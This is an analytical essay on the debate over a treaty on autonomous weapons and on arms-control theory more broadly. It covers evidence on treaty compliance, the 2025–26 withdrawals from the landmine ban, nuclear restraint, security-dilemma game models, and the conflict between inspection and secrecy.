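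Some governments that do want a treaty are flexible about its form. Switzerland would accept a mixture of binding and non-binding parts, and Norway wants guidelines alongside prohibitions. Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that the public debate hides this middle ground by presenting the choice as a treaty or nothing. He thinks states may agree on more than they realise, but allows that they may agree on less.

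### Is existing law enough?

Russia and the United States both object that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Whatever the technology, it requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. On this view, a special treaty would either repeat the existing rules or go out of date as the technology changed, and governments would do better to work out what the existing rules require.

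The ICRC agrees that the law applies but says general principles give too little direction to the people who build and use the weapons. In September it told the committee that the experts had restated the principles when they should have turned them into operational guidance, and called this "a missed opportunity". Austria feared a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". In March, Belgium had argued that commanders want a clear framework because they will have to answer for what these weapons do, and that arms makers and AI companies want to know their legal risks.

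Turkey unintentionally gave the treaty's supporters some of their best evidence. It said that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the detailed rules on protecting civilians, and that accepting the experts' text did not mean accepting that the same rules bind every state as custom. The United States, India and Israel have not ratified that protocol either, although the United States accepts many of its rules as customary law. "Existing law" therefore imposes somewhat different duties on different states, and some of the governments that call it sufficient have accepted less of it in writing. A new protocol could at least give its parties the same duties.

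### Is it too early to define the weapons?

In 2023 the United States objected that governments had "basic disagreements" about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was. This was a fair point at the time, because nobody can obey a ban on something undefined, and a loose definition might cover weapons that armies have used for decades.

The objection is much weaker now that the experts have agreed on a definition. The United States itself praised it as flexible and clear. The ICRC (2026) called an earlier version "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. Turkey still regards the definition as merely descriptive, and In den Bosch had to explain on the record what "specific group of targets" meant. Lawyers will find wording to dispute, but treaties often contain phrases like that.

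Requests for more time now concern other questions. The United States wants to settle in more detail how existing rules apply, and when states should review a weapon again after modifying it. Norway and the ICRC replied that governments could settle these points during negotiations. Norway noted that the parties held expert meetings alongside their negotiations on a protocol on unexploded munitions in the early 2000s. Their reply seems right to me as a matter of procedure, but it leaves out the political pressure on a government to accept the result once it starts negotiating.

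### Might autonomous weapons spare civilians?

Russia told the committee that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce the harm that humanitarian law exists to limit. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has developed this argument most fully. He argues that a machine does not panic, tire or take revenge, and that it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, because it has no life to protect. If some machines are therefore better than soldiers at avoiding civilian harm, banning them would lead to more civilian deaths.

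The ICRC's main answer, in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), is that the users of an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. Without that knowledge, a commander can hardly judge whether an attack is proportionate. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that the systems also struggle with context, so the risk of misidentifying a target is "incredibly high".

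Both sides could be right about different weapons. A system that shoots down incoming missiles over the sea poses far less danger to civilians than one that hunts for people in a town. The ICRC's proposal allows for this difference, since it would ban only unpredictable weapons and those that target people, and would restrict the rest. The hope of sparing civilians is therefore a good argument against a ban on all autonomy, which the ICRC does not propose, but a weaker one against the ICRC's actual rules. Armies also want autonomy mainly for reasons other than sparing civilians. Blanchard lists reach, speed, low cost, relief from shortages of soldiers, and the ability to keep working when the enemy jams the radio link.

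### Would a ban bind only the honest?

Singapore, which is not hostile to a treaty, told the committee that many would see a binding instrument as the gold standard, but that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. Cheating would also be hard to detect, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical and may differ only by a software update. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would find it very hard to check how each drone chose its target.

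Supporters reply that having no rules also helps the unscrupulous. According to A News, the UN human rights office warned before the conference that unless states ban autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could obtain them increasingly easily. A ban would give governments grounds to stop companies from making and selling these weapons. New Zealand argued that common obligations would also strengthen compliance with existing law.

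These replies do not solve the problem of verification, which is the weakest point of the proposed treaty, and the convention has no inspectors of its own. But the objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is enough, because existing law also relies on armies to obey it and is just as hard to check inside a drone's software. A government that trusts humanitarian law to restrain its enemies can't consistently reject a protocol because enemies might break it. It can only argue that the protocol would demand more of honest states and so give cheats a greater advantage.

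### Would the UN gain control of a critical technology?

The United States voted against the General Assembly's resolution on military AI in 2025, saying it risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association. That explanation covered only the military AI resolution, but the worry extends easily to the one on autonomous weapons. The same AI methods can guide a weapon or a delivery robot, so rules meant for armies might reach into civilian research and company secrets. India and Turkey have similar concerns about research, though their politics differ from those of the United States.

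The resolution gives little support to the fear. The Assembly used it to arrange a three-day meeting and ask UN officials to summarise the discussion. The Geneva process is even less threatening, because the United States can block anything it dislikes there. The kind of protocol the ICRC wants would restrict certain weapons and how they are used, and would not put a UN body in charge of AI.

Some people do want more than that. At the September meeting, an observer from the campaign group Maat for Peace called for transferring AI technology to developing countries to prevent a monopoly. But observers have no vote, and the seven governments that proposed negotiations were asking for limits on machines that kill without human control. If the United States is really worried about demands for technology transfer, it could have offered to negotiate a protocol that excluded them, but it offered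 five years of work on guidelines instead.

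## Does a yes vote show that a state would accept binding limits?

Governments usually have to explain why they refuse a law, but seldom why they support one, and nobody at the UN makes supporters say what they would give up. The 163 states that backed negotiations on autonomous weapons in October 2026 probably include some that would scrap weapons to comply with a treaty and many that have no such weapons.

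Treaty membership should be better evidence than a vote that a state would accept binding limits, since members take on legal duties and mostly comply with them. But they may comply because most treaties require little of them.

### Easy treaties are easy to keep

In the early 1990s several scholars, including the American lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, pointed out that states mostly keep international agreements even though they are rarely punished for breaking them. They inferred that governments seldom cheat on purpose, and usually fall short because the wording is vague, they lack money or staff, or economic and social changes are beyond their control. On this view, the remedy is help and discussion, and sanctions do little good.

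Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but rejected the inference that this was good news about cooperation. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need so many rehearsals. Her own district has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing, and counts about the same low number of mistakes in both. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking that an orchestra short of practice will choose easier music, such as Haydn rather than Mahler.

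Governments rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may show only that they chose undemanding treaties. Downs and colleagues argued that the important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. For example, a strict ban on a weapon that none of its parties wanted has no depth.

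Deeper treaties also give states more reason to cheat. Downs and colleagues showed this with a model of two countries that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff if they had no agreement. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains even more if it keeps its own tariff high while the other cuts. Say that a country gets C in each period while both keep the treaty, N in each period without a treaty, and D in the one period when it cheats before the other notices. The other then retaliates by dropping the treaty for T periods. Cheating does not pay as long as

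D − C ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ) × (C − N)

The left side is the one-off gain from cheating. The right side is what the cheat loses during the retaliation, with later losses counting slightly less because of δ (0.95 in their example). As the agreed cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if a cheat can expect two periods of retaliation. A treaty that cuts them by more than about 37 per cent does not hold even if the retaliation would last for ever. Weapons are probably a harder case than tariffs, because a state that cheats on a weapons ban might gain an advantage that no later retaliation can undo.

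Much of the history of arms control fits the argument. The American-Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at the number the two sides already had or were building, and let them add missiles on submarines. Its successor, signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and states broke it far more often. Japan cheated systematically, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit.

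The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are the main difficulty for Downs and colleagues. The START agreement of 1991 cut American and Soviet strategic warheads by about 40 per cent, and a 1987 treaty abolished a whole class of missiles. Neither had enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues replied that these treaties may be shallower than they look, because the Soviet system whose arms production they limited was about to disappear. This explanation is less convincing for the 1987 treaty, which the Soviet Union signed four years before the country collapsed. Their argument is also hard to test, because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so anyone can call it shallow after states have kept it.

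### What treaties change on average

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt to measure the effects of treaties. The team used the methods that medical researchers use to pool clinical trials. They searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 studies that had measured the impact of a treaty among more than two countries. Only about 82 of those gave enough detail to combine their results, which covered 53 treaties, as Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* reported.

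The team sorted the treaties into six fields: environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only the trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Security treaties had no significant intended effect. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may have signed human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing they would face few consequences for ignoring them.

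The team also compared treaties' procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. Trade treaties worked with or without it, possibly because a country can always punish a trading partner by raising its own tariffs. Treaties from small forums did better than those from large ones. These findings suggest that the Geneva convention on conventional weapons, which has 128 parties, a consensus rule and no sanctions, is unlikely to produce an effective treaty.

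This evidence has limits. To compare child labour with pollution and wars, the team converted every result into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its uncertainty. A small effect in a large dataset can therefore score higher than a large effect in a small one, and security researchers often have few cases. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that many treaties outside trade either did not work or lacked rigorous study. The orchestra problem may also affect the finding on enforcement, since governments that agree to sanctions may be the ones that already meant to comply.

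The timing of the effects is also ambiguous. Studies that measured a treaty's impact around its signing found the largest effects, those that measured it at ratification found much smaller ones, and those that waited until the treaty came into force found none. Poirier told Nautilus that negotiation itself might matter more than the later law, because it brings news coverage and puts governments in touch with international bodies and often with campaigners. But governments may sign a treaty when they have already decided to change, and that change would also show up around the signing.

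An average effect of zero is weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that most states would accept fair limits. States could produce that result by signing treaties and ignoring them, but also by signing treaties that required only what they were already happy to do.

### How joining can still change a state

The usual reply is that a government which joins a treaty because joining is easy may find it harder to change its mind later. Inspectors arrive, the armed forces stop planning for the weapon, and opponents of a new programme can call it illegal. If neighbours join too, the government may have less reason to want the weapon.

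The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the obvious test case. In *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Kaplow calls the system built around it a surprising success. Statistics can't easily settle whether the treaty restrained its members. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that the data do not show whether a country joined because it had no plans for a bomb or dropped its plans because it had joined. Nuclear programmes are secret, so researchers disagree about which states had one and when it ended. Also, so few states have built a bomb that small changes to the data can change the result.

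Iraq joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and then worked secretly on a bomb. Arms control experts later concluded that it might have been less than a year from its first test at the time of the 1991 war, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had missed the programme, then tightened its inspections considerably. Iraq's promise had meant very little, but the treaty gave other governments an inspection system they could strengthen once they learned of the programme.

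The landmine ban is better evidence that joining a treaty changes what states do, because mines are cheap and almost any army could have them. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and that 157 of the treaty's 162 members say they hold no stockpiles. Some of those mines were surely old and due for disposal, but an army that wanted to be able to use mines later would have kept many of them, since storing a mine costs little.

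### Five states leave the landmine ban

Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) notes that members of the treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined between 2003 and 2005, and Finland and Poland in 2012. None of them expected a Russian invasion when it joined. The treaty's wording never changed, but after 2022 they had to give up much more to comply.

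On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. Two weeks later Finland announced that it also planned to leave. The Baltic states notified the UN on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notification, so the Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

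The five gave Russia's war against Ukraine as their reason for leaving. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) explains that they left before they were at war themselves because the treaty does not let a member withdraw during an armed conflict. Ukraine was already at war and could not withdraw. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended, arguing that nobody could have foreseen such circumstances when it joined. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine has since produced and used new mines, some of them delivered by drone.

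The plans of the five states suggest that they were serious about leaving the treaty. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from Polish manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Finland had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015. The treaty therefore changed Finland's arsenal for about a decade, and Finland must now pay to rebuild its stockpile.

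Norway also borders Russia and stayed in the mine ban treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, told Fouche of Reuters in April 2025 that it was important to keep a global stigma against mines. In the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Foreign Minister Eide on Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania, and Poland* (2025), he argued that disarmament treaties are especially relevant in times of conflict. He is right, because a mine ban that applied only in peacetime would be close to useless. Norway's position is easier than Finland's, however, because its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long, in the far north, while Finland's is more than 1,300.

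Other members did not follow the five out. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined during the withdrawals, which left the total at 162. In the final report of their December 2025 meeting, the members expressed "regret", and New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Most of these critics are far from any likely invader. Colombia is a partial exception, since armed groups there still lay mines.

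The low number of departures, five out of 166 members, is misleading because few members face a threat like Russia. Of Russia's six neighbours in NATO, five left. But Russia, which has the world's largest stockpile of mines, never joined the ban. The departures show that these governments would not keep a limit their main enemy had refused, but not what they would do under a law that Russia had also accepted and that others could check.

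### A voluntary declaration that most states declined

Governments can hesitate to sign even a text with no legal force. On 5 February 2026, at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles, but the United States and China did not. The declaration affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. Signatories would share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security", according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. The declaration does not seem to have required any of them to give up a weapon.

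Far more countries had endorsed the modest blueprint at the Seoul summit. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, though these were also voluntary. Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, which left some countries unsure of their position. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but feared restraining themselves while their adversaries pressed ahead.

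At a meeting in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a declaration of voluntary principles on military AI. Two months earlier, 167 states had voted for the General Assembly's resolution on the subject. The gap exaggerates the difference in support, because many of those states did not go to Spain and a minister may need clearance at home to sign a declaration. Even so, a government that will not sign voluntary principles seems unlikely to ratify binding ones.

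Which countries signed is more encouraging than how many did. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, all of which have military uses for AI. Since the principles did not restrict Ukraine's drones, its signature is better evidence of how it wants to use such weapons than of whether it would give any up.

### Four kinds of yes

A state with no prospect of getting a weapon gives up nothing by voting to ban it. The Marshall Islands have no army, so their membership of the landmine ban is little evidence of how they would behave with an enemy at the border. Such a yes vote may still be sincere. One can identify these states by checking whether they have the money, industry and reason to get the weapon within a few years. Most countries clearly don't have all three for nuclear weapons. Autonomous drones are far cheaper, so many governments with no prospect of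 getting them today may soon have one, and their votes will then be stronger evidence.

**A state shielded by an ally** can renounce a weapon because the ally will use it on its behalf. The test for such a state is what its government does when it starts to doubt its ally. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme after the United States withdrew a division of its troops in 1971, and dropped the programme a few years later under American pressure. Alliances do not explain everything, since Norway, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states all have NATO's protection but made different choices about mines.

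A state that expects others to block a treaty can support it without having to accept its limits. The consensus rule in Geneva makes this easy, and as long as Russia objects, nobody learns which of the treaty's supporters would ratify it. Opening a treaty in a forum where no state has a veto would show which states join. Governments did this with the nuclear ban treaty in 2017. Sweden voted to adopt the text, but two years later its government decided not to sign it. Some of the states now calling for a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably do the same.

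**A state that would make sacrifices** is the only kind whose yes vote fully supports the popular claim. Such a state might destroy weapons that still work, cancel a successful programme, let foreign inspectors into its factories, or stay in a treaty that a hostile neighbour has not joined. Lebanon's decision to join the landmine ban in the middle of a conflict seems to be an example, though mines have long endangered Lebanese civilians and membership may help attract money for clearing them. A government can belong to more than one group, as Norway does by being both shielded and willing to make some sacrifices.

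### Capable states that gave up the bomb

Perhaps twenty states, depending on what counts as a programme, have worked towards a nuclear weapon and then stopped. All of them had some prospect of getting one, so their restraint is much better evidence that a state would accept limits than the restraint of a country that had no such prospect.

Many of the states that gave up nuclear weapons programmes had an ally. American pressure ended the programmes in Taiwan and South Korea, where Washington could threaten to withdraw the protection that made a bomb less necessary. Sweden was officially neutral when it gave up its weapons research in the 1960s, but its planners quietly counted on American help in a war. These governments accepted a limit because they could rely on another country's weapons, and they might not have accepted it otherwise.

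South Africa is different, because it had no protector and had built six bombs. It dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. By then Cuban troops had left Angola, where South African forces had fought them, the Cold War was ending, and the white minority government was preparing to negotiate an end to its rule. South Africa therefore gave up its weapons when it had lost most of its reasons for keeping them.

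Argentina and Brazil came closest to accepting limits that required a real sacrifice. Both ran secret enrichment programmes under military rule, though historians dispute how serious either was about building a bomb. After civilians returned to power in the 1980s, the two governments opened their plants to each other, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency through which inspectors from each country check the other's facilities. Neither had a strong guarantee of protection from a nuclear-armed ally, and each gave up an option that its main rival could also have pursued.

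Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, years after they had agreed with each other to forgo nuclear weapons. Downs and colleagues would expect this order, in which the treaty recorded a choice the two states had already made. The choice was still real, and it was possible because each state could inspect the other.

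## Is refusal a sign of fear or of ambition?

Argentina and Brazil gave up the option of building a bomb once each could inspect the other's nuclear plants. Most rivals cannot inspect each other this way, so they have to guess at motives from what they can see, which is mainly weapons. Weapons are poor evidence of motive, because a government may buy the same ones whether it fears an attack or plans one.

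### Why arming does not reveal motive

In the security dilemma, one state's defensive arming makes others less safe, so they arm too. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account. People can put bars on their windows without threatening their neighbors, but a country can seldom make itself safer without threatening another. Before 1914, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could seize German trade and colonies. Britain objected to Germany's new fleet, which it thought could only be meant for attack. Jervis thought the British were right that Germany had built the fleet against them, but that they overlooked how threatening their own navy looked to Germany.

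Governments that overlook a rival's fear tend to treat its complaints as an admission of guilt. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. But a Soviet government with no plans to attack might still have worried about the alliance. There was a simpler oversight in a British army memorandum of 1903, which compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the Afghan border and concluded that Britain should build, without considering that neither might.

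The opposite mistake can be worse. Many in Britain thought misplaced suspicion had helped cause the First World War, so in the 1930s the government treated Hitler's grievances as limited and legitimate. That would have been a good policy if Germany had been content with its borders, but Hitler wanted to expand them.

A state's motives are easier to judge when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, because peaceful states can then recognise each other by what they buy. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain answered that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack, and asked why it needed more arms. But as the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga joked, whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at", and most weapons can serve either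 purpose.

When attack is easier than defence, even states content with what they have want stronger forces than their rivals, because equal forces won't protect them. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2017) reports in *Why the World Needs an International Cyberwar Convention* that most experts think cyber weapons favour attack, though she argues that defence has the edge. Autonomous drones can be used for both attack and defence, as Ukraine is building them to hold its territory and Russia is building them to take it.

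### What do great powers want?

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that great powers want above all to survive, can never be certain what the others intend, and have no world government to protect them. He concludes that each should gather as much power as it can, since the strongest state is the safest. On this view, ambition grows out of fear, so it hardly matters which of them motivates a refusal. Any great power that expected to win a lasting lead in a weapon would refuse to give it up.

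Kenneth Waltz, another American theorist, differed from Mearsheimer mainly in thinking that states usually want enough security rather than as much power as possible. A state that grabs too much frightens the others into uniting against it, so a sensible government stops when it feels safe. Waltz still expected wars, because states that want only safety can frighten each other into fighting. The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, think the two theorists have much in common, since both believe that mistrust can force conflict on states that would prefer peace.

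Randall Schweller objected that if every state were satisfied and knew that the others were too, nobody would have much to fear, so some states must want what belongs to others, or at least seem to. Charles Glaser likewise distinguishes states that seek security from "greedy" ones that want more than security requires, and adds that a greedy state may also be insecure. A greedy state may still decide that an arms race isn't worth the money if conquest is difficult and its rival will match every new weapon.

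Schweller and Glaser come closest to the popular claim that a few actors cause the trouble. If Mearsheimer is right, the refusers are the states strong enough to hope for a lead, and others would refuse in their position. The voting record doesn't fit Mearsheimer's view very well. Belarus voted against the autonomous weapons resolution in October 2026, while Britain and France, which are far stronger, did not. The United States also switched its vote between 2024 and 2025, although its power had hardly changed. Mearsheimer could fairly reply that non-binding votes are a weak test of his theory.

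### An example with numbers

Suppose two rivals must each decide whether to build a new weapon, and neither will see the other's choice in time to react. The invented payoffs below show how much one rival values each outcome.

| Outcome | Security-seeking state | The same state, with inspection | Dominance-seeking state | The same state, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
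| It arms alone | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains itself alone | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Trust it needs before it restrains itself | above 2/3 | above 1/3 | no amount is enough | above 2/3 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other side restrains itself. A security-seeking state can expect 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from arming. Restraint is better only when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which requires *p* > 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to keep a treaty will therefore refuse it, even though mutual restraint is the outcome it wants most.

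Inspection helps because a state that learns in time that its rival is cheating can start to catch up. Restraint by one side alone is then less disastrous for that side, and might be worth 1.5 instead of 0. This makes the expected value of restraint 1.5 + 2.5*p*, which is more than 2 + *p* when *p* is above 1/3, so the government that refused at 60 per cent would now sign.

The dominance-seeking state values arming alone at 5. Arming is worth 2 + 3*p* to it, which is always more than the 4*p* it expects from complying. Even if its rival were certain to comply, it would get 5 by arming and 4 by complying. Inspection doesn't change its choice, because complying is then worth 1.5 + 2.5*p*, which is still less than 2 + 3*p*. Heavy enough penalties can change it. If sanctions or a rival's build-up cut the gain from arming alone to 3, the state would face the same 2/3 threshold as the security-seeking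 one. If they cut it only to 4.5, the state would still arm.

So inspection reassures states that refuse out of fear, but restraining ambitious states takes enforcement. Enforcement also requires inspection, since governments can't punish cheating they haven't detected, and they must be willing to punish it. The hawkish National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains in a paper that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Threats can also backfire on a state that is merely afraid by giving it another reason to think its rivals are hostile.

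Both sides have to trust each other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse a general version of this game in which a "bad" state always arms, and show that trust in only one side is not enough. Suppose everyone knows that country A is peaceful, but A thinks there is only an even chance that B is. With the payoffs above, A will arm. B knows this, so it arms too, even if it is peaceful.

The payoff of 5 can come from fear rather than greed. Jervis points out that governments cannot bind their successors, so a state that trusts its rival's present leaders may still fear the next ones. A permanent lead would protect it against them, so it might value that lead more than mutual restraint. This is the hardest case to deal with, because fear makes the state act like a dominance-seeker. Inspections would reassure it only if they looked certain to last for decades.

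### How a peaceful state can prove it

A government's promise of good intentions is weak evidence, since a hostile government would make the same promise. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), looked for actions that a peaceful state would be more willing to take than a hostile one. His main case was Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who announced in 1988 that he would cut his armed forces by half a million men without asking for anything in return. A leader planning to expand would have been unlikely to do this.

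In Kydd's model, two states meet twice, with less at stake the first time. Both lose the same amount if they cooperate and the other cheats, but a hostile state that cooperates also gives up a chance to exploit the other, which only it values. Peaceful states are therefore always more willing to cooperate, and there is always some size of first step that they will risk but hostile states won't. If the two sides trust each other very little, that step has to be smaller.

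Mearsheimer's allies reply that a concession of the right size may hardly ever exist in practice. They argue that an aggressor will also make a small concession and wait for a better moment, while a frightened state won't dare make a large one.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. A computer assigned each player to be peaceful, earning most by cooperating with a partner who cooperated, or hostile, earning most by cheating such a partner. Players knew their own type and the odds that their partner was peaceful. Each pair played two rounds, and the stakes in the first ranged from one fifth to twice those in the second.

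The effects ran in the direction Kydd predicted. When the first round was worth least, hostile players made more than 40 per cent of the cooperative moves, so cooperating was weak evidence that a player was peaceful. When it was worth most, peaceful players made nearly 85 per cent of the cooperative moves. Pairs of peaceful players did best when the first round's stakes were in between.

But the students did much worse than the model implies. Even when each partner had a two-in-three chance of being peaceful, pairs of peaceful players cooperated in the second round at most 54 per cent of the time. Peaceful players refused to cooperate in the first round 43 per cent of the time when cooperating would have paid. An observer who took every refusal as a sign of hostility would have misjudged many peaceful players. We can't infer from students playing for at most two dollars a round how often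 governments make the same mistake, since governments have better information and far more to lose.

It also helps if one side moves first where the other can see it. With the payoffs in the table, restraint makes sense for a security-seeking state that moves first if it has at least an even chance of facing a peaceful rival, because a peaceful rival will see its restraint and copy it. If the rival mistakes restraint for arming one time in ten, the chance must be at least about 56 per cent.

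Acemoglu and Wolitzky also found that two peaceful states eventually learn to trust each other if both know when one has misread the other. But if a state that restrained itself doesn't know that its rival saw something else, a single mistake can start a conflict that never ends. Inspectors who publish their findings may therefore be useful even when no one is cheating. Kydd had concluded that conflicts between two security-seeking states are probably a small share of all conflicts. That would support the popular claim, since most conflicts would then involve at least one hostile state. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that the share need not be small when states meet repeatedly.

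### Inspection can reveal too much

Frightened states rarely inspect each other, even though inspection might ease their fear. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspectors who can see whether a state is cheating can usually see other things too, including how to attack it.

They model one state that might arm and another that wants assurance that it won't. Any agreement between them has to meet two requirements:

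- **Transparency.** Inspectors must see enough that secret arming would probably fail.
- **Security.** Inspectors must not see so much that the other state would rather use the information to attack or pull ahead than keep the agreement.

Suppose inspectors must be able to visit at least 60 per cent of a country's bases to deter cheating, but visits to more than 40 per cent would reveal enough for a successful first strike. No number of visits would then both deter cheating and be safe, so the agreement fails even though both states want it and would be better off with it.

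Iraq is a striking case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the security office that both hid the weapons programmes and protected him personally. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as proof that he had weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Saddam did plan to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, but he kept the inspectors out to protect himself.

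Weakness can also make a state secretive. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how low its forces' stocks were, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". The naval treaties of the same period avoided this problem because spies and newspapers could easily keep track of battleships. During the Cold War, satellites similarly kept track of missile silos.

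The 1987 treaty abolishing American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because the missiles moved around on launchers. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides settled for much narrower access, and the Americans designed a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving a factory without revealing the design of other missiles. Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of these talks, and Vaynman argues in a new book that political upheaval can also help enemies reach agreements, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

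Coe and Vaynman argue that, with good enough monitoring, it would not matter whether either side was ambitious, because even a government that wanted superiority would rather get it cheaply by treaty than pay for an arms race. This is true only if the treaty gives each side roughly what it would have won in the race. A state that expects to win might well sign a treaty that preserved its lead, but it would not have the same reason to sign an equal one. Their theory helps explain why arms control is rare, but ambition is still a separate obstacle to a just law.

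The conflict between transparency and security is probably severe for autonomous weapons. To check whether a drone chooses its own targets, inspectors would need to examine its software, and anyone who knows how it recognises a tank also knows how to disguise one. Turkey's refusal in Geneva to share source code or training data could therefore come from a real security concern. Civilian uses are another obstacle to a treaty. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) notes that almost all technology has them, and that governments don't want a treaty to limit the valuable ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) says that a ban on all military AI is probably unworkable for this reason, but that states could agree to limit particular uses.

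A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a state was complying would solve much of the problem if both sides trusted it. After what happened in Iraq, a government with powerful enemies has some reason to distrust it.

### Signs that separate the motives

Refusing verified equal limits is the best evidence of ambition, because in the example above a security-seeking state accepts them once inspection is good enough. The record on autonomous weapons is therefore weaker evidence than campaigners think. Nobody has yet offered Russia or the United States an equal limit with inspections, so neither has refused one. The Soviet rejection in 1946 of the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, is ambiguous for a similar reason, since the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working.

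A government may also refuse because it hopes for better terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes this as a trade-off between the shared benefits of a deal and each side's wish for the best possible terms. A government that is only bargaining should be able to name terms it would accept. Russia has told the Geneva committee that it sees no convincing case for any new restriction, which is hard to read as bargaining.

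A state that accepts limits can also mislead others about its aims. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), by the historian John Maurer, lists advantage over a rival among the main reasons states negotiate limits, alongside disarmament and stability. In 1935 Hitler agreed to keep his navy to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's. This required little of him, because his navy was far below that limit, and he renounced the agreement in 1939.

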